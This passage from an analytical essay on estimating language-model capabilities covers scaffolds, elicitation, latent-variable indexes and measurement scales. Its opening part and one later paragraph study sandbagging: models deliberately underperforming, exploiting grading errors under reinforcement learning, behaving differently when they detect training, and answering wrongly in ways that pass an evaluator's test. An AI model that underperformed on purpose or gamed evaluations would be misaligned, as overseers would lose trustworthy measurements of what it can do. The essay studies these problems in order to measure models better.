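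Locked models do not solve this problem, even though their suppression is known. Researchers set the amount of suppression when they train the lock, whereas another model's suppression depends on how that model responds to being tested. Comparing transcripts with those of earlier models has a similar weakness, because the judge's examples of ability come from models that were trying to succeed.

A better approach is to remove the suppression before measuring. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tried this with models trained to underperform on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, using weaker AI models as supervisors. Fine-tuning on the supervisors' answers disrupted the underperformance, and reinforcement learning then restored full performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the models to exploit grading errors. When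 the supervisor was much weaker than the model, fine-tuning alone left part of the model's ability hidden.

The combined method worked only if the model could not tell training from real use. A model that could tell them apart was able to perform well in training and then underperform again. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, a news report on the study, adds that the tasks were short and single-step. It also says that underperformance added by narrow fine-tuning may be more superficial than deception a model learns by itself.

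## Whether a model has a single capability to recover

Calling a score an underestimate assumes that the model has a definite capability. The corresponding assumption is safe for a compound, because Ki is constant for a given compound and receptor under stated conditions such as temperature and buffer. Ki also has a meaning outside the competition assay. Its logarithm is proportional to the free energy of binding, so a tenfold difference in Ki at 25 °C always corresponds to about 5.7 kilojoules per mole. A laboratory can also label the compound, measure its Kd directly and check that the two constants match.

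Evaluators have no such independent route to a model's capability, and they don't all use the word for the same quantity.

### Four definitions that can disagree

Capability could mean a model's performance in a reference scaffold, its average performance over many scaffolds, its best performance under any permitted elicitation, or how well it would perform if it tried. Suppose models A and B run in a reference scaffold, R, and two others, S and T. A scores 60% in R, 68% in S and 61% in T, while B scores 65%, 40% and 75%. A declines a fifth of the tasks in every scaffold, and B attempts them all.

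| Definition of capability | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the reference scaffold | 60% | 65% | B |
| Average over the three scaffolds | 63% | 60% | A |
| Best score in any scaffold | 68% | 75% | B |
| Best score on the tasks attempted | 85% | 75% | A |

The score in the reference scaffold is the easiest to measure, and it is what the estimator for benchmark scores predicts. Like Ki, it has to be reported with the conditions of measurement, which for Ki include the temperature and the buffer. But a chemist who knows the heat of binding can calculate how Ki changes with temperature, whereas no law relates B's 65% in R to its 40% in S.

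An average depends less on one arbitrary choice. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly looks for consistent behaviour across groups of similar test conditions, and warns against treating a single failure as a missing ability. However, the population and its weights are hard to choose. If T has twice as many users as R or S and the evaluator weights it accordingly, A averages 62.5% and B 63.8%, reversing their order. The averages would also change whenever someone released a popular new scaffold, even if both models stayed the same.

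The best achievable performance matters most for safety, but it depends on what the evaluator permits. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success within a computing budget. It classes tasks with almost no chance of success as out of reach, those above a chosen threshold as reliable abilities, and the rest as in between. The number of attempts allowed also matters. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

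The best score found in a search can also be too low or too high. It can be too low because an incomplete search misses good scaffolds, and too high because picking the highest of several noisy scores favors scores raised by chance. If ten scaffolds suit a model equally well and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Testing the winning scaffold again on new tasks removes this upward bias.

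The last definition comes from a conditional analysis of ability in philosophy, on which a sleeping pianist can play a sonata because she would play it if she tried. Some philosophers have extended this analysis to language models without assuming that models have intentions. They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that the model was aiming at the task. One test is whether the output changes when the evaluator changes a relevant detail and stays the same when only the wording changes. If a model is adding 17 and 25, replacing 25 with 26 should change its answer, but replacing "plus" with "added to" should not. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test, then checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

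This deals well with refusals and random answers, which are weak evidence of ability, but discarding outputs can overstate the ability of a model that declines the hardest tasks. Out of every 100 tasks in S, A solved 68 and declined 20, so it would have scored between 68% and 88% if it had tried them all. At the bottom of that range, it is behind B again. The test can also miss deliberate underperformance. A model that works out each sum correctly and then adds 1 would pass, because its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording. The evaluator would keep all its wrong answers and conclude that it can't add.

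### Starting from a theory of capability

Because the definitions disagree, an evaluator has to choose one before estimating anything. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference from some theory of capability, even when nobody has stated the theory. They propose writing the theory down first and deriving the estimation method from it. Their example is

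score on a question = true accuracy + phrasing effect + settings effect + context effect + random error

Jo and Wilson then turn to phrasing. They define true accuracy as the average over all natural ways of asking the question, so phrasing effects average to zero by definition. A benchmark normally contains only one phrasing of each question. If a model scores 70% on it, its true accuracy might be 70% with no phrasing effect, or 60% with a phrasing effect of +10 points. They prove that the scores cannot separate these cases when the phrasings share their writers' habits. Adding varied rewordings of the questions would help, but adding more questions in the same style would not.

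Original and reworded questions produced systematically different scores in 38 of 56 comparisons, which covered seven small open models on eight tasks. The largest difference was about 15 points. In two other comparisons, rewording changed the scores of GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini by up to 8 points. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered the score of one Llama model and raised those of a Qwen and a Gemma model. Applying the same correction to every model would therefore have made some of these scores less accurate.

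The new average depends on which rewordings it uses. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings of the GPQA science questions, so "true accuracy" there means accuracy over the phrasings that one model tends to produce. Stating the definition lets readers see this choice, and another evaluator can repeat the calculation with different phrasings. A benchmark that averages over scaffolds could allow the same checks by publishing its scaffolds and their weights.

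### Eliciting an ability or supplying it

Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as the model's own work, because a scaffold can add to the result it is meant to reveal. If the scaffold includes a calculator, part of the score on an arithmetic test comes from the calculator. The equivalent in a binding assay would be a probe that produced signal without binding to anything, but assays have control wells to remove background signal.

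An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, gave parts of the solution to six small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model broke each question into steps and solved each one. When a small model failed a question, the team gave it the answer to the first step, then to the first two, and so on up to all but the last. They call this help scaffolding, as teachers do. It consists of information added to the question rather than a program around the model.

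To find out whether the intermediate answers or the layout helped, the team ran a control on questions about dates and times. For each of three models, they took more than 500 questions that it had failed unaided and solved once it had enough of the intermediate answers. By construction, its score was 0% without those answers and 100% with them. When the team replaced the answers with placeholders, the models solved only 7.6%, 13.3% and 14.4% of the questions, so the answers accounted for most of the gain.

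The control may understate the layout's effect, because a prompt that presents a step as finished but hides its result could confuse a model. Still, the control shows that a failed task can become solvable without any change in how well the model reasons. An and colleagues use the higher scores to locate the step where a model gets stuck, rather than counting them as improved capability.

Models with the same unaided score can respond differently to this help. On 61 questions that combined unit conversion with arithmetic on durations, Llama-3.2-3B and Granite-3.3-2B each solved about 10% unaided. When given intermediate answers, Llama solved another 31% and Granite another 59%. An evaluator who treated the help as elicitation would give Granite a much larger correction, even though the intermediate answers came from another model in both cases.

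One solution is to report the two kinds of performance separately. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task as

capability = probability of success when the evaluator sets the prerequisites to a given state

Prerequisites are the earlier steps that a task depends on. Natural capability is the success rate when the evaluator supplies none of them, intrinsic capability is the rate when the evaluator supplies correct ones, and resilience is the rate when the evaluator supplies false ones. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of questions about a set of charts, but 75% when the evaluator gives it the correct readings from the charts. The 35-point difference measures the effect of supplying the readings, not whether a better prompt would have helped the model read the charts itself.

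Fine-tuning is harder to classify. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. A password-locked model's hidden ability is latent by this definition, because the password is a prompt that brings it out. But an evaluator who doesn't know the password might still need fine-tuning to bring out the ability, so the need for training shows only that the prompts the evaluator tried didn't work. *Bits That Count* found that the amount of training needed gives a further clue to whether the ability was latent.

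An evaluator could use the idea of a control well for a scaffold by running the scaffold with a much weaker model. If a model that solves almost nothing in a plain scaffold solves 30% of the tasks in a sophisticated one, the tools or stored instructions probably account for much of that score. Subtracting 30 points from a stronger model's score would be wrong, though, because the stronger model might have solved those tasks anyway.

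Whether to remove what the software supplies depends on the purpose. Removing it helps someone compare what two models contribute, but an assessment of what a criminal could do with a model and ordinary software should include all of it.

### One number for many benchmarks

Even with a fixed scaffold and a clear boundary, a model may be good at one kind of task and poor at another. The Epoch Capabilities Index nevertheless gives each model a single number. It is Epoch AI's continuing public version of the method that Ho and colleagues used to put many benchmarks on one scale. Apart from an allowance for guessing, the underlying equation is

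log-odds of a benchmark score = slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty)

A benchmark has a steep slope if its scores climb quickly as models improve. A model whose capability is 1 unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if it is 3. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark, provided other models link the benchmarks they did take.

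The equation has no scaffold term. Epoch AI acknowledges that capability estimates can vary with how models are evaluated, and that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. To add a scaffold correction, an evaluator would have to divide the correction's log-odds shift by the benchmark's slope. A shift of 0.49 corresponds to 0.49 units of capability on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but only 0.16 units on one with a slope of 3.

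The main evidence for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlations are nearly as high across subjects as within them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper treats this partly as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

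These correlations are high largely because the sample mixes old and new models. Epoch AI notes that models released far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Suppose a model's abilities in mathematics and coding share a common part that improves over time, and each also has a separate part with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the common part has a standard deviation of 1.5 across many years of models, the correlation between the two abilities is 0.90. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.3 among models released in the same month, the correlation among those models is 0.26. A single capability score could therefore separate generations of models very well but predict poorly which of the models released in a given month is better at coding.

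### Size, capability and measurement error

Larger models also tend to do better on everything, so a common factor may partly reflect size. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after controlling for parameter count. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between groups, but leaves much of it unexplained.

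Kearns argues that each of the two usual ways of estimating capabilities leaves something out. Latent factor models, which come from psychology, allow for measurement error but ignore size. Observational scaling laws summarise a model's benchmark scores in a few components and use them to predict other scores. They relate the components to scale, but they treat every quirk of a benchmark as part of the model's capability. His structured capabilities model combines size with measurement error:

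capabilities = weights × ln(parameter count) + remainder

log-odds of score = loadings × capabilities + measurement error

The loadings measure how important each capability is for each group of questions, and the log-odds are adjusted for guessing. Of the five capabilities Kearns fitted, the largest two accounted for 41% and 36% of the tests' shared variance, and the third for 14%. In an ordinary factor model of the raw percentages, a single factor had accounted for 72%.

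He concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size, but his own comparison suggests that changing from percentages to log-odds broke it up. When he used log-odds without size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The number of capabilities a study finds therefore depends partly on its measurement scale.

Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one group of questions at a time, estimating the capabilities from the other 18, and using the weaker 80% of scores on the left-out group to predict the top 20%.

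| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the improvement came from one group, temporal sequences, which both methods predicted badly. The stronger result is that both methods had less than half the error of predictions from parameter count alone. Scores on some tests contain information about scores on other tests that model size does not provide.

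A scaffold correction can still work when models have several capabilities. Suppose a scaffold adds 1 to every model's coding ability and nothing to its research ability. On a benchmark that weights coding at 0.8 and research at 0.2, every model's log-odds rise by 0.8, so the same correction works for all of them. On a benchmark with the opposite weights, the rise is only 0.2. The evaluator would therefore have to measure the shift on each benchmark and could not take it from an overall index such as Epoch's.

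### A scale without a natural unit

A more basic objection is that even a single, well-defined capability might have no natural unit. The Rasch scale has no fixed zero, which doesn't affect the differences between models, but the size of those differences depends on the assumption that equal steps in capability mean equal steps in log-odds. An analyst could replace every capability c with e^c, change the curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores, but gaps that were equal on the first scale would be unequal on the second. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar complaint about the testing of human ability, where he says researchers assume without checking that a trait is measurable in this way.

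The choice of scale affects how much progress METR's time horizons show. If a model series' horizon grows from 1 hour to 2 and then to 4, the two improvements are equal on a logarithmic scale, but the second is twice as large in hours. Both descriptions come from the same fitted curves, so the models' successes and failures cannot establish whether progress was steady or accelerating. A later rescaling of Epoch's index likewise changed GPT-5's score from 2.65 to 150, although the model had not changed.

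This undermines claims that one model is twice as capable as another and complicates attempts to detect faster progress. In simulations, Epoch AI could detect a doubling in the rate of improvement within two to three months, but a change of rate on its scale reflects a change in how fast capability is improving only if equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in capability.

The objection matters much less for predictions. A scaffold correction converts one score into another, and an evaluator can check the result by running the model in the reference scaffold. If the prediction is right, it doesn't matter whether the log-odds in the calculation correspond to anything physical. Epoch AI compares its capability numbers to chess ratings, which predict who will win even though they depend on who else plays and have an arbitrary zero.

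Ki supports extrapolation further than a latent variable does. Once a laboratory knows Ki, it can calculate how much of a receptor the compound will occupy at concentrations it has never tested, as long as the assumptions of the binding equation hold. A capability estimate is supported only by data from models and tasks like those in the fit. Kearns's predictions got worse when they moved from the weaker 80% of scores to the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error rose from 0.860 to 1.156, and on temporal sequences it rose from 1.7 to 5.9. Evaluators most want to extrapolate to the strongest models, for which a latent variable has the least data.
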